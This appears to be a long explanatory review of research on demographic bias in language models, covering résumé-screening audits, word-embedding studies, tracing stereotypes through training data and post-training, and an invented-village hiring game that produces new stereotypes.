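Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent bias, but other details can still reveal a person's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version mentioned Mandarin and a robotics club, and another mentioned Tamil and classical Indian dance.

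The 18 models could easily infer the applicants' backgrounds from these clues. In direct comparisons with a version that lacked the extra details, Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian applicants did worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, Chinese men again ranked highest on average and Malay women ranked lowest. The success rates of the best and worst groups differed by only about 6 to 7 percentage points on average, so the rankings make the differences look larger than they are.

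In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, which conflicts with Rozado's results. The clues may explain this, because the men's résumés mentioned hobbies like chess and building computers, while the women's mentioned hobbies like baking. A model could score the computer builder higher because the hobby suggests technical skill, rather than because the applicant is a man.

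Tan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that usefulness fully explains the models' choices. First, the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs, even though a robotics club should help more in some jobs than others. Second, when the stated language was the only difference, all four models tested chose the version suggesting a Chinese applicant most often. No job in the study required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin might still seem useful. The study cannot fully separate a preference for Chinese applicants from a preference for Mandarin speakers.

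### Surnames and invented surgeons in India

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether Indian surnames that suggest caste affect how four models score résumés. The study compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution, to other surnames. Across 14 job descriptions in fields such as computing, medicine and law, it found no statistically significant association between surname group and either scores or shortlisting.

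Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one version of a surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave Rahul Damor 30 and Rahul Tiwari 70. In other cases, the applicant with the surname from a protected group scored higher. These differences are unfair to the applicants, but they look more like erratic scoring than a consistent caste stereotype.

A separate test used first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. Only one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed significant differences. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

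The researchers also asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations. Less than 0.3% of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, compared with 91% to almost 100% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Despite this strong association between gender and medical specialty, three of the four models showed no significant gender difference when they scored résumés, which gave them qualifications to assess.

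### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different models, jobs and signals, so comparing their main results cannot show why they conflict. Changes made within a single study are more useful for finding the cause.

**Comparing two applicants can reveal a preference that doesn't show when they are scored separately.** Rozado's models show this most clearly. But forcing a model to choose may also turn a slight leaning into a decision. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, allowed ties when five recent models ranked applicants for jobs, loans and medical treatment. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

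The models usually described these obvious comparisons as tests of fairness, so their choices might have been less biased than usual. In a less obvious version, the applicants' qualifications also varied, and models rarely mentioned fairness when asked what the request was for. Even there, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons, which also included ratings and yes-or-no decisions, after correcting for the number of tests.

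**Stating an identity has a small effect when a name already reveals it.** When Rozado added a gender line to the CVs, the models chose women 58.9% of the time, up from 56.9%. This increase is too small to explain the advantage for men that Tan and colleagues found. Hobbies and languages differ from names mainly because they also indicate what the applicant can do.

**A résumé gives the model something to use besides the stereotype.** Without one, the wording of the prompt can decide whom it chooses. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to answer with different personalities. The share of women it chose rose from 41% to 95% when it was told to be open to new experiences, and fell to 11% when it was told to be disagreeable. However, the disagreeable version refused to choose in 64% of cases.

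**Older models sometimes favour different groups from newer ones.** Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to accept or reject one applicant at a time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White applicants or men. Most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. This could explain why early and recent audits disagree, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the study cannot show that models in general changed.

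The bias also depends on what the model is asked to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with a male and a female version. All five gave the men higher salaries, by 1% to 3% on average. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women in Rozado's test, so a model can apparently prefer women when choosing whom to hire and still estimate lower salaries for them.

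Part of this pay gap came from the wording, because the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models also wrote warmer recommendations for women and more assertive ones for men, but they mostly repeated the descriptions the researchers had inserted.

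Realistic detail can also strengthen a bias. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the job. The resulting gaps of up to 12 percentage points favoured Black applicants and women. A model that looks neutral in a short test may therefore behave differently in a company's hiring system.

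### Checking the theory's predictions

The predictions derived from Fiske and colleagues' theory are about how treatment changes between jobs, which most hiring studies were not designed to measure. The table compares each prediction with the result that comes closest to testing it.

| Group | Prediction | Closest result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Advantage in caring jobs, disadvantage in law and engineering | Rozado: larger advantage in jobs with more women, but no clear disadvantage anywhere | Partly |
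| Working mothers | Disadvantage in law | None of these studies | Untested |
| Older people | Large disadvantage in law and medicine | None of these studies | Untested |
| Asian Americans | Advantage in engineering and law, disadvantage in childcare | Vohra and Ravikiran: no significant difference for Asian names, without a comparison of these jobs | Job pattern untested |
| Black Americans | Disadvantage that is smaller for applicants with professional careers | Wang and colleagues: small advantage in most models | No, but social class untested |
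| Disabled people | Disadvantage in law and medicine | Wang and colleagues: small average penalty that did not vary significantly with pay | Average only |

The evidence is strongest for women. Several studies found a trend in the predicted direction, but when models were given CVs, the predicted reversal in jobs such as engineering did not appear. Even without CVs, Llama 3.1 preferred men in construction but chose men and women equally often in personal care, where the theory predicts a clear preference for women.

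The models may have favoured whichever gender usually does each job, and the trend may have little to do with warmth. Rozado, like Wang and colleagues, sorted jobs by the share of women in them, and no study measured how much warmth each job requires. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that have similar shares of women but require different amounts of warmth.

The average penalty for disabled applicants fits the stereotype of low competence. If that stereotype explains the penalty, the penalty should be larger in jobs that demand more competence, but it shows no significant trend with pay. Pay is only a rough measure of those demands, so this result doesn't rule out the stereotype as the reason. Estimating the penalty separately for childcare aides and lawyers would be a better test, and the design already includes enough occupations to make similar comparisons.

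Two of the untested predictions, about age and motherhood, involve the clearest mixed stereotypes. Keita and colleagues included an age range in their applications but kept it the same for both versions of each applicant, so they did not test the effect of age. They found that calling a woman "Mrs", which suggests she is married, affected the salary only in GPT-3.5, but this does not test the effect of motherhood.

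The most direct test of the theory would have the same model rate applicants for warmth and competence and then decide whom to hire. A simulation in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) came close to this. Its simulated recruiters rated more attractive candidates as warmer and, to a lesser extent, more competent. Their overall impressions correlated with hiring at 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The reported significance level implies only about 50 observations, too few to detect a relationship of that size reliably. The simulation also did not separately estimate how warmth and competence affected hiring, so it can't show whether either one matters more in some jobs than in others.

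## Tracing stereotypes to the text models learn from

A model's resemblance to people in its stereotypes doesn't prove that it learned them from people's writing, because biases can also come from post-training or from results the model receives during a task. The hypothesis that models inherit stereotypes from text makes four more specific predictions, each of which could be proven wrong.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
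|---|---|
| The training text contains the association | The text lacks the association or contains the opposite one, yet the model has it |
| The association appears as the model learns language | The model has it before training, or acquires it long after becoming fluent |
| Different text produces a different association | Models trained on very different text end up with the same one |
| The association exists before post-training | The base model lacks it, even in a test that base models can handle |

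A base model starts from random numbers and learns only from text, so in a loose sense most of what it associates with a group must come from that text. It is harder to tell whether particular regularities in the text, such as which words appear near each other, predict which stereotypes the model acquires and whether those stereotypes later affect its decisions.

### Word embeddings and surveys

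Researchers first looked for stereotypes in text by using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To see whether "nurse" leans male or female, a researcher can draw a line from "he" to "she" and measure where "nurse" falls along it.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings and reported that the embeddings contain human-like biases. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings to trace gender and ethnic stereotypes over 100 years, including decades with few surveys. Their measures correlated with surveys at 0.65 for beliefs about gender, but only 0.15 for beliefs about ethnicity.

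Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, investigated why embeddings recover some beliefs better than others. They asked 247 people to rate 57 kinds of people, such as nurses, senators and thugs, on 17 scales. The scales covered goodness, strength, activity, age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, and links to seven institutions such as medicine and the family. They then compared these ratings and three older survey datasets with 12 publicly available embeddings.

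The average correlation across all methods and scales was 0.32. The choice of scale mattered more than the choice of method. Embeddings recovered gender and links to institutions well, but recovered race poorly.

The main reason seems to be that people's answers varied much less on some scales than on others. The correlation between this variation and the embeddings' accuracy was 0.91. If people think that most of the 57 kinds of people have a similar racial mix, an embedding has little to recover. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list with strong racial associations but few gendered ones might have reversed the result. A low average correlation for race is therefore poor evidence that the text lacks racial stereotypes.

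The results for individual beliefs support this explanation. With the best method for each scale, the embeddings ranked 74.9% of beliefs correctly relative to others, and they ranked the most extreme ones almost perfectly. Survey respondents estimated that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs were Black, the two highest figures on the list. The embedding ranked both perfectly but was much less accurate for "liberal".

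This fits the first prediction for extreme and widely shared stereotypes, but leaves it uncertain for milder ones. Failing to find an association is also weak evidence that none exists, because the researcher may have tested for it with the wrong words. When Joseph and Morgan measured gender with the survey's own labels instead of "he" and "she", the correlation fell by about 0.5.

### Jobs in a model's own training text

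Embeddings show what is in the text they were built from, which may not be the text a particular language model learned from. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, examined Dolma, the public collection used to train OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For most jobs, women's share in the text was below their share of the American workforce.

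The researchers then had the base model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The model also underrepresented women in most jobs, and its share of women in each job correlated strongly with the share in Dolma. The text and the workforce figures disagreed, and the model followed the text, so this is better evidence that the model inherited the pattern from the text than a match with workforce figures would be.

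The table shows how far the gender mix was from an even split, on average. A score of 0 means half men and half women, 0.25 means a typical split of 75 to 25, and 0.5 means only one gender.

| Occupations | Training text | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
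| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the gender imbalance in its training text. The counting method could explain part of the increase. "He thanked the nurse" counts as a male sentence about nursing even if the nurse is a woman, and such errors make the gender balance of different jobs in the training text look more alike. These errors are less likely in the model's continuations about a nurse's typical day, where "he" or "she" is more likely to refer to the nurse.

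Post-training made the gender balance more even in computing and less even in healthcare support, as we would expect if it raised the share of women in nearly every kind of job.

In the post-training examples for OLMo 7B, 61% of the gendered words linked to jobs were male, so the examples do not easily explain the extra women. Thaler and colleagues suggest that examples more balanced than the original training text could still have moved the model towards women.

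Gadhia and colleagues found a similar puzzle in Olmo 3. The odds that the model made a character a woman more than doubled after the first stage of post-training, and the post-training examples can't explain the increase. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and their mentions of the 15 occupations in the study were mostly male.

The differences between jobs were far larger than this shift. Across all stages of Olmo 3, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter, while post-training only tripled the odds for a typical job. Word counts may therefore explain which jobs a model associates more with women, but not why post-training raises the odds of a woman in almost all of them.

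Unlike OLMo 7B, the base version of Olmo 3 overrepresented women in nearly every job. The studies used different prompts, which could explain the difference. If the difference comes from the pre-training text, Olmo 3's should mention women at work more often than Dolma, the text used for OLMo 7B. Gadhia and colleagues counted words only in the post-training examples, so this prediction remains untested.

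### When stereotypes appear during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can test these to see when a stereotype appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for more than 780 checkpoints. These included checkpoints from three sizes of OLMo 2, with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and from the smaller Pythia models.

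The test uses pairs of sentences from two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and the second describes it as full of "diligent" people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The test doesn't require a model to follow instructions, so it works on base models.

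The researchers also tried BBQ, the multiple-choice test that GPT-4 had passed. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letters regardless of the question, which could make a biased model look neutral.

Stereotyping in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. The table shows the model's CrowS-Pairs scores, in percent. Between the last two columns, the model also went through mid-training, a shorter period of training on selected text.

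| Type of stereotype | Untrained | 7% of pre-training | End of pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Gender | 56.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Race | 52.6 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Age | 34.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| Disability | 52.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| Religion | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |

A score of 50% should mean that a model has no overall preference, but the untrained model's scores ranged from 20.7% to 56.9%. It knew no language, so these scores must come from accidental features of the sentences, such as their length or spelling. The change from the starting score is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%. For example, the score for religion rose 23 points during training, although the final score is still below 50% and would seem to show that the model rejects religious stereotypes.

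The timing fits the second prediction. By step 130,000, the overall score had completed 88% of its rise during pre-training, and a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage had reached 72% of its final value. The two measures correlated at 0.90 across the 40 pre-training checkpoints, but almost any two measures that rise during training would correlate. A closer test has to compare individual stereotypes with the training text.

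### From word pairs to model preferences

Yahia and colleagues made this comparison with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*))]

*P*(*u*) and *P*(*v*) are the probabilities of finding each word, and *P*(*u*, *v*) is the probability of finding them together. Suppose a collection has a million passages. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them and "gentle" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about two passages (1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000). If they appear together in 16, that is eight times as many as expected, and the PMI is log₂ 8, or 3.

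If "stern" also appears in 2,000 passages but shares only four with "nurse", its PMI is log₂ 2, or 1. This is 2 less than for "gentle", which means that the association between "nurse" and "gentle" in the text is four times as strong as that between "nurse" and "stern". The researchers calculated this difference for each pair of benchmark sentences, counting two words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other in a large sample of the model's training text.

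They then tested whether a larger PMI difference went with a stronger preference for the stereotyped sentence. Word frequency could produce a misleading correlation, because models give common words a higher probability in almost any sentence. The researchers therefore used partial correlations to remove the influence of word frequency and sentence length. They ranked the sentence pairs by PMI difference and by model preference, predicted both rankings from word frequencies and sentence lengths, and correlated the errors in the two sets of predictions.

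The models showed no such correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply, then stayed fairly stable through the rest of pre-training and post-training. In the finished base models, it was also clearly positive for most types of stereotype.

This is more specific evidence for inheritance than a similar average score, because it links the stereotypes a model prefers to those in its training text. However, it does not show that the word pairs caused the preference. Text that often puts "nurse" near "gentle" probably also contains stories that portray nurses as gentle without using the word, and a model could learn from those too. To test whether the word pairs are the cause, researchers have to change the text.

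### Changing the random start and the text

Models trained on identical text can still differ, because training starts from random numbers and presents the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were similar, from 48.8% to 52.8%. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so each pair changes the score by more than a percentage point.

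These differences show how much variation to expect when the text stays the same. The researchers also tested 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different collections of text, called data recipes. The table compares the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the scores in each set, in percentage points.

| Score | Ten seeds, same text | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1.21 | 1.77 |
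| StereoSet, all | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |

Changing the training text produced only slightly more variation overall than changing the random seed. On CrowS-Pairs, it produced about twice as much variation for gender but about the same amount for race. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size. Each recipe also used only one seed, so a difference between two recipes may be partly due to chance.

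Some changes to the training text had effects too large to dismiss as luck. Training on one recipe, DCLM-Baseline, gave a score of 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs. Keeping only the 10% of its documents that a filter for educational pages ranked highest lowered the score to 55.4%, and keeping only the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. StereoSet scores also fell, from 61.9% to 60.3% and then 60.0%. This is the clearest support for the third prediction, though the scores may also have fallen because the filtered text had fewer everyday sentences like those in the benchmarks.

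Other changes had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit from the Dolma collection brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions. A different quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score of one collection by 3.7 points and lowered another's by 1.9. Mixing two collections could produce a higher StereoSet score than either did alone.

An effect that changes direction with the benchmark may reflect the benchmark more than the text. Yahia and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are limited, and they used a version of CrowS-Pairs in which other researchers had revised some sentences. Neither benchmark measures warmth, competence, or how strongly people hold a stereotype. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the tests of seeds and recipes used models of a billion or fewer, much smaller than the models most people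 use.

The recipes were also fairly similar. Most were mixtures or filtered versions of large web collections, which probably share many stereotypes. All 25 models scored above 50% overall on both benchmarks. A stronger test would use text from a different culture or period.

### A model trained on nineteenth-century novels

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. The novels date from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and contain about 7.6 million tokens (words or parts of words). Unlike modern web collections, they include no text written by machines, so the model could not have learned a stereotype from another model. The researchers also did no post-training, so whatever the model associated with women, marriage or class came from the novels.

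The model imitated the period's dialogue but could not sustain a plot for long. The researchers were more interested in its internal activity, which is hard to interpret because a single component can respond to several ideas at once. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's activity into a larger set of features and allow only a few to be active at a time. Each feature is then more likely to respond to one recognisable idea.

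They gave the model 665 short prompts labelled with 11 concepts, such as family, wealth, duty and scandal, and looked for features that responded more often to one concept than to the rest. The first of the model's eight layers had four selective features and the seventh had 147. The links between concepts also became more tangled in later layers. The clearest and most stable features concerned gender and kinship.

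This shows that a model can form organised representations of a text's main themes from that text alone. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because detecting that "the girl" refers to a woman is different from encoding a belief about what women are like. The labels also overlapped. "His wife" counted as an example of marriage, women and men, so a feature that responded to both women and marriage might reflect the prompts more than the novels.

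The study also trained only one model. Most English text mentions men, women and families, so a model trained on newspapers or engineering manuals might have developed similar features. To test the third prediction, researchers would need a second model with the same design, trained on different books. They could then have both models complete sentences about unmarried women or tradesmen, and check whether each model's completions reflected the books it was trained on.

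### What stays the same inside the model

The fourth prediction is that stereotypes exist before post-training. They did in OLMo 2 1B, whose overall CrowS-Pairs score was 59.7% both before and after post-training. Because two models can have the same score for different reasons, Yahia and colleagues also compared the internal activity of base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

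Researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the word the stereotype was about, such as "Italy". This weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activity in one place in the model at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. If restoring one place brought back most of the preference, that place helped to produce the stereotype. The important places were similar before and after post-training.

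The researchers also restored each post-trained model's activity using a copy from its base model, and vice versa. At the noised word's position in the first layer, this worked almost as well as using the model's own activity. The results differed by at most 0.024 on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the preference. Post-training had evidently kept much of the mechanism that produced these stereotypes.

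It did change their strength in some cases. Preferences for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5. They shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, but that change could be due to chance. Preferences for racial stereotypes fell by 2% to 4% in all three models, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

### Why sentence scores and hiring results differ

These small changes seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' hiring results, in which post-training made preferences for women and Black applicants about five times as large. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) also found an effect on age. They tested base and post-trained versions of ten models on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal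 race, gender and age.

Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back applicants over 45, and the callback rate for these applicants was lower in eight of the ten models. A stereotype of older people as low in competence would predict this kind of disadvantage. However, the graduation date may carry information besides age, since the same work history can look less impressive for someone who left university 30 years ago.

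Sentence scores measure stereotypes, while hiring choices measure which applicants a model favours. A sentence score shows whether a model assigns a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" as a description of a group. A base model can express such a stereotype as soon as it has learned some language. A sensible hiring choice also requires the ability to compare applicants, which base models can barely do. An association that a base model already has may therefore affect its choices only after post-training has taught it to compare applicants.

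The age result fits this explanation. Bone and colleagues examined checkpoints of the Olmo models and found that the penalty for older applicants grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The models' ability to choose applicants by their qualifications also improved most during this stage.

In the sentence tests, OLMo 2 1B had acquired most of its preference for age stereotypes 7% of the way through pre-training, and its score was the same after post-training as at the end of mid-training. The models may therefore have learned the stereotype from text and begun to apply it in hiring only after they learned to make hiring decisions. Bone and colleagues instead describe the age bias as new, and their evidence does not rule this out, because the example answers could also have taught the bias.

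Post-training also adds a general leaning towards women, which better performance does not explain. Many sentence pairs cannot detect this leaning. For example, if a model becomes more likely to write about women, the invented sentences "the woman was emotional" and "the woman was calm" both become more likely, and the score stays the same. But when a model chooses between a man and a woman, the leaning helps the woman. Post-training could therefore make a model more likely to hire women while leaving its stereotypes about them intact.

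The two measures can differ widely on race. After post-training, OLMo 2 1B still preferred the racial stereotype in 56.3% of pairs, while most of the instruction-tuned models in the hiring study favoured Black applicants. These were different models, but a single model could do both. Thaler and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures of a model's internal associations often did not predict its behaviour in practical tasks.

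The preference for Black applicants, which base models also show slightly, could still come from the training text, even though human employers favour White applicants. Employers rarely publish their reasons for ignoring an application, so their discrimination may leave little trace in text, whereas people write a great deal in favour of equal opportunity. A model could therefore learn both the stereotypes and the arguments against discrimination.

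### An experiment that could settle the question

The studies of sentences and hiring used different models, sizes and definitions of bias, so the explanation above is still an inference. A single experiment could test it by measuring both outcomes with one family of models, one body of text and one set of human ratings.

The researchers would first ask a sample of Americans to rate how warm and competent society considers several dozen groups to be, and how much warmth and competence various jobs require. They would use these ratings both to determine which sentence in a pair counts as stereotyped, such as one that calls older people forgetful, and to predict which applicants would lose out for which jobs.

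Next, the researchers would make a copy of the pre-training text and edit its passages about older people so that words for competence and incompetence appeared near them equally often, leaving everything else unchanged. They would train several models with different seeds on the original text and several on the edited copy. They would then give every model two kinds of post-training, one with the standard examples and one without any examples that mention a demographic group.

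The reduced post-training matters because it teaches a model to compare résumés, which a base model can't do, without showing it examples of how to treat older people. The models would probably need at least 3 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in the study by Wang and colleagues.

The hiring penalty could be the number of extra years of work experience an older applicant needs for an even chance against a younger one. This measure would not grow just because a model became better at the task. The table shows invented results for three possible explanations.

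| Pre-training text | Examples about groups | Text is the source | Post-training is the source | Post-training amplifies the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Left out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Left out | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Edited | Included | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Original | Included | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three explanations give the same penalty in the last row, which is the only row that a study of ordinary post-trained models can observe. The other rows separate them. Researchers could estimate each contribution with an equation:

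penalty = *a* + *b* × text + *c* × examples + *d* × text × examples

Here "text" is 1 for the original and 0 for the edited version, and "examples" is 1 if post-training included the examples about groups and 0 otherwise. A large *b* would mean that the penalty came from the pre-training text, and a large *c* would mean that it came from post-training. A large *d* would mean that post-training strengthened something the model had learned during pre-training.

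The researchers would fit the same equation to the sentence scores and test both outcomes at checkpoints throughout training. If the reconciliation is right, editing the text should reduce both the sentence scores and the hiring penalty, while leaving out the examples should have little effect on the sentence scores. If editing the text reduced only the sentence scores, the hiring penalty would have to come from something other than that text. Repeating the experiment with women as the edited group would test the harder case, in which a model may keep the stereotype and still favour the group.

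## Stereotypes that models form about invented groups

A model's bias about women or older people could always come from its training text, because people have written about both groups for centuries. Researchers can remove most of that influence by inventing groups. If no text describes a group's members and a model still comes to treat them as suited to cleaning but not to medicine, it can't have copied that stereotype from people.

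Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *SCoUT*, ran this test in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* with people from four invented villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The names are not completely new to models, because Bai et al. (2022) had already used them in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*. But the main experiment in that article presents the four groups as equal, so the article gives a model little reason to prefer one of them.

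Recognising a published experiment could still change how a model behaves. *Minimal-group* studies divide people into arbitrary groups and test whether they favour their own. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), naming the classic study in the prompt raised one model's refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% for the original groups, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% for groups based on a coin flip. Wu and colleagues' test differs from these studies because the models don't belong to any of the villages, so they have no group of their own to favour.

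### The Toma City hiring game

In the prompt, the model is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City. There are 20 jobs, including lawyer, doctor, childcare aide and janitor, with five from each of the four warmth and competence classes. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one person from each village applies. The model gets no other information about the applicants. It picks one, is told whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. Every hire has a 0.9 probability of being a good fit, whatever the village or job, but the prompt doesn't mention this.

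The game comes from an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who tested 1,310 people using similar job classes. Some participants chose whom to hire, while others watched the mayor choose at random. Those who chose separated the villages by job more, and afterwards rated the villages as more different in trustworthiness and competence.

One participant mostly hired Aimas for jobs such as doctor, Tufas for jobs such as lawyer, Wekis for jobs such as childcare aide and Rekus for jobs such as janitor. This person then rated Aimas as warm and competent, Tufas as competent but not warm, Wekis as warm but incompetent, and Rekus as neither. These ratings match the four combinations of warmth and competence in Fiske and colleagues' theory, although the groups did not differ.

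### How equal groups end up in different jobs

The false impressions arise because the player learns only about the people it hires. Suppose it has no initial opinion and estimates each village's success rate in a class of jobs as:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

In their simulations, Bai et al. started with an estimated chance of success of 1/2 for every village. Suppose the player hires an Aima as a doctor and the hire fails, which happens one time in ten. The estimate for Aimas in that class of jobs falls to 1/3, while the others stay at 1/2. When a veterinarian job opens, the player treats it as similar and tries a Tufa, who succeeds. The estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, and a second success raises it to 3/4. Even if the next Tufa fails, the estimate is still 3/5, higher than for any other village.

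Meanwhile, an Aima has succeeded as a janitor, so the player keeps hiring Aimas for similar work. Aimas would succeed as doctors nine times in ten, but the player never finds out because it doesn't hire another Aima as a doctor.

An early success can have the same effect as an early failure, because it raises one village's estimate above 1/2, and a player who always picks the highest estimate then has no reason to try the others. Staying with one village doesn't lower the player's expected reward, since every village is equally good. In the 2022 simulations, a standard strategy for balancing exploration with reward also concentrated on one group when all groups were equally good. When success rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it chose the best group most often.

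### The stratification index

Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a stratification index. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's hires are spread across the four job classes:

*H* = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p*)

index = average over groups of (2 − *H*)

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that fall in each class, and a class with no hires adds nothing to the sum. A group contributes 2 bits if all its hires are in one class (entropy 0), 1 bit if they are split equally between two classes (entropy 1), and 0 bits if they are spread evenly across all classes (entropy 2). For example, if two groups each work in only one class, a third is split equally between two classes, and the fourth is spread evenly, the index is (2 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 1.25. Wu and colleagues average the index over all runs of the game.

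Random assignment scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each village gets only about ten hires, so chance makes the split across classes uneven. People scored 0.84, the same as if every village had 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in another and 10% in a third. The frontier models (the most advanced from each family in the study) averaged 1.39, the same as if every village had 85% of its hires in one class and 15% in another.

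The index measures how unevenly a model sorts villagers into classes of job, not whether it favours one village. If a model gave every job to Tufas, they would be spread evenly across the classes and add 0 to the index, even though the other villages got no work. The index also records only whom the model hired. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate the villages as well, which is closer to measuring a stereotype.

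Newer and larger models sorted the villages more. When asked for an answer directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, more than eight times the score of the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's score was no higher than random assignment would produce, perhaps because the model made little use of the results. Models that did better on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, tended to do worse in the game. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the trend may not have continued in later models.

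### Do the biases change from run to run?

Wu and colleagues compared each village's mix of jobs across runs. The mix should vary if models learn these biases during the game, but stay the same if the village names already suggest certain jobs. Their measure of variation is zero when the mix never changes and rises as the mixes differ more. They also repeated the game with real racial groups and jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group.

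| Groups | Who made the choices | Stratification index | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | People | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Invented | Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| Invented | OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Invented | Claude Sonnet 4, direct prompt | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| Real racial groups | GPT-4o, direct prompt | 1.52 | 0.14 |
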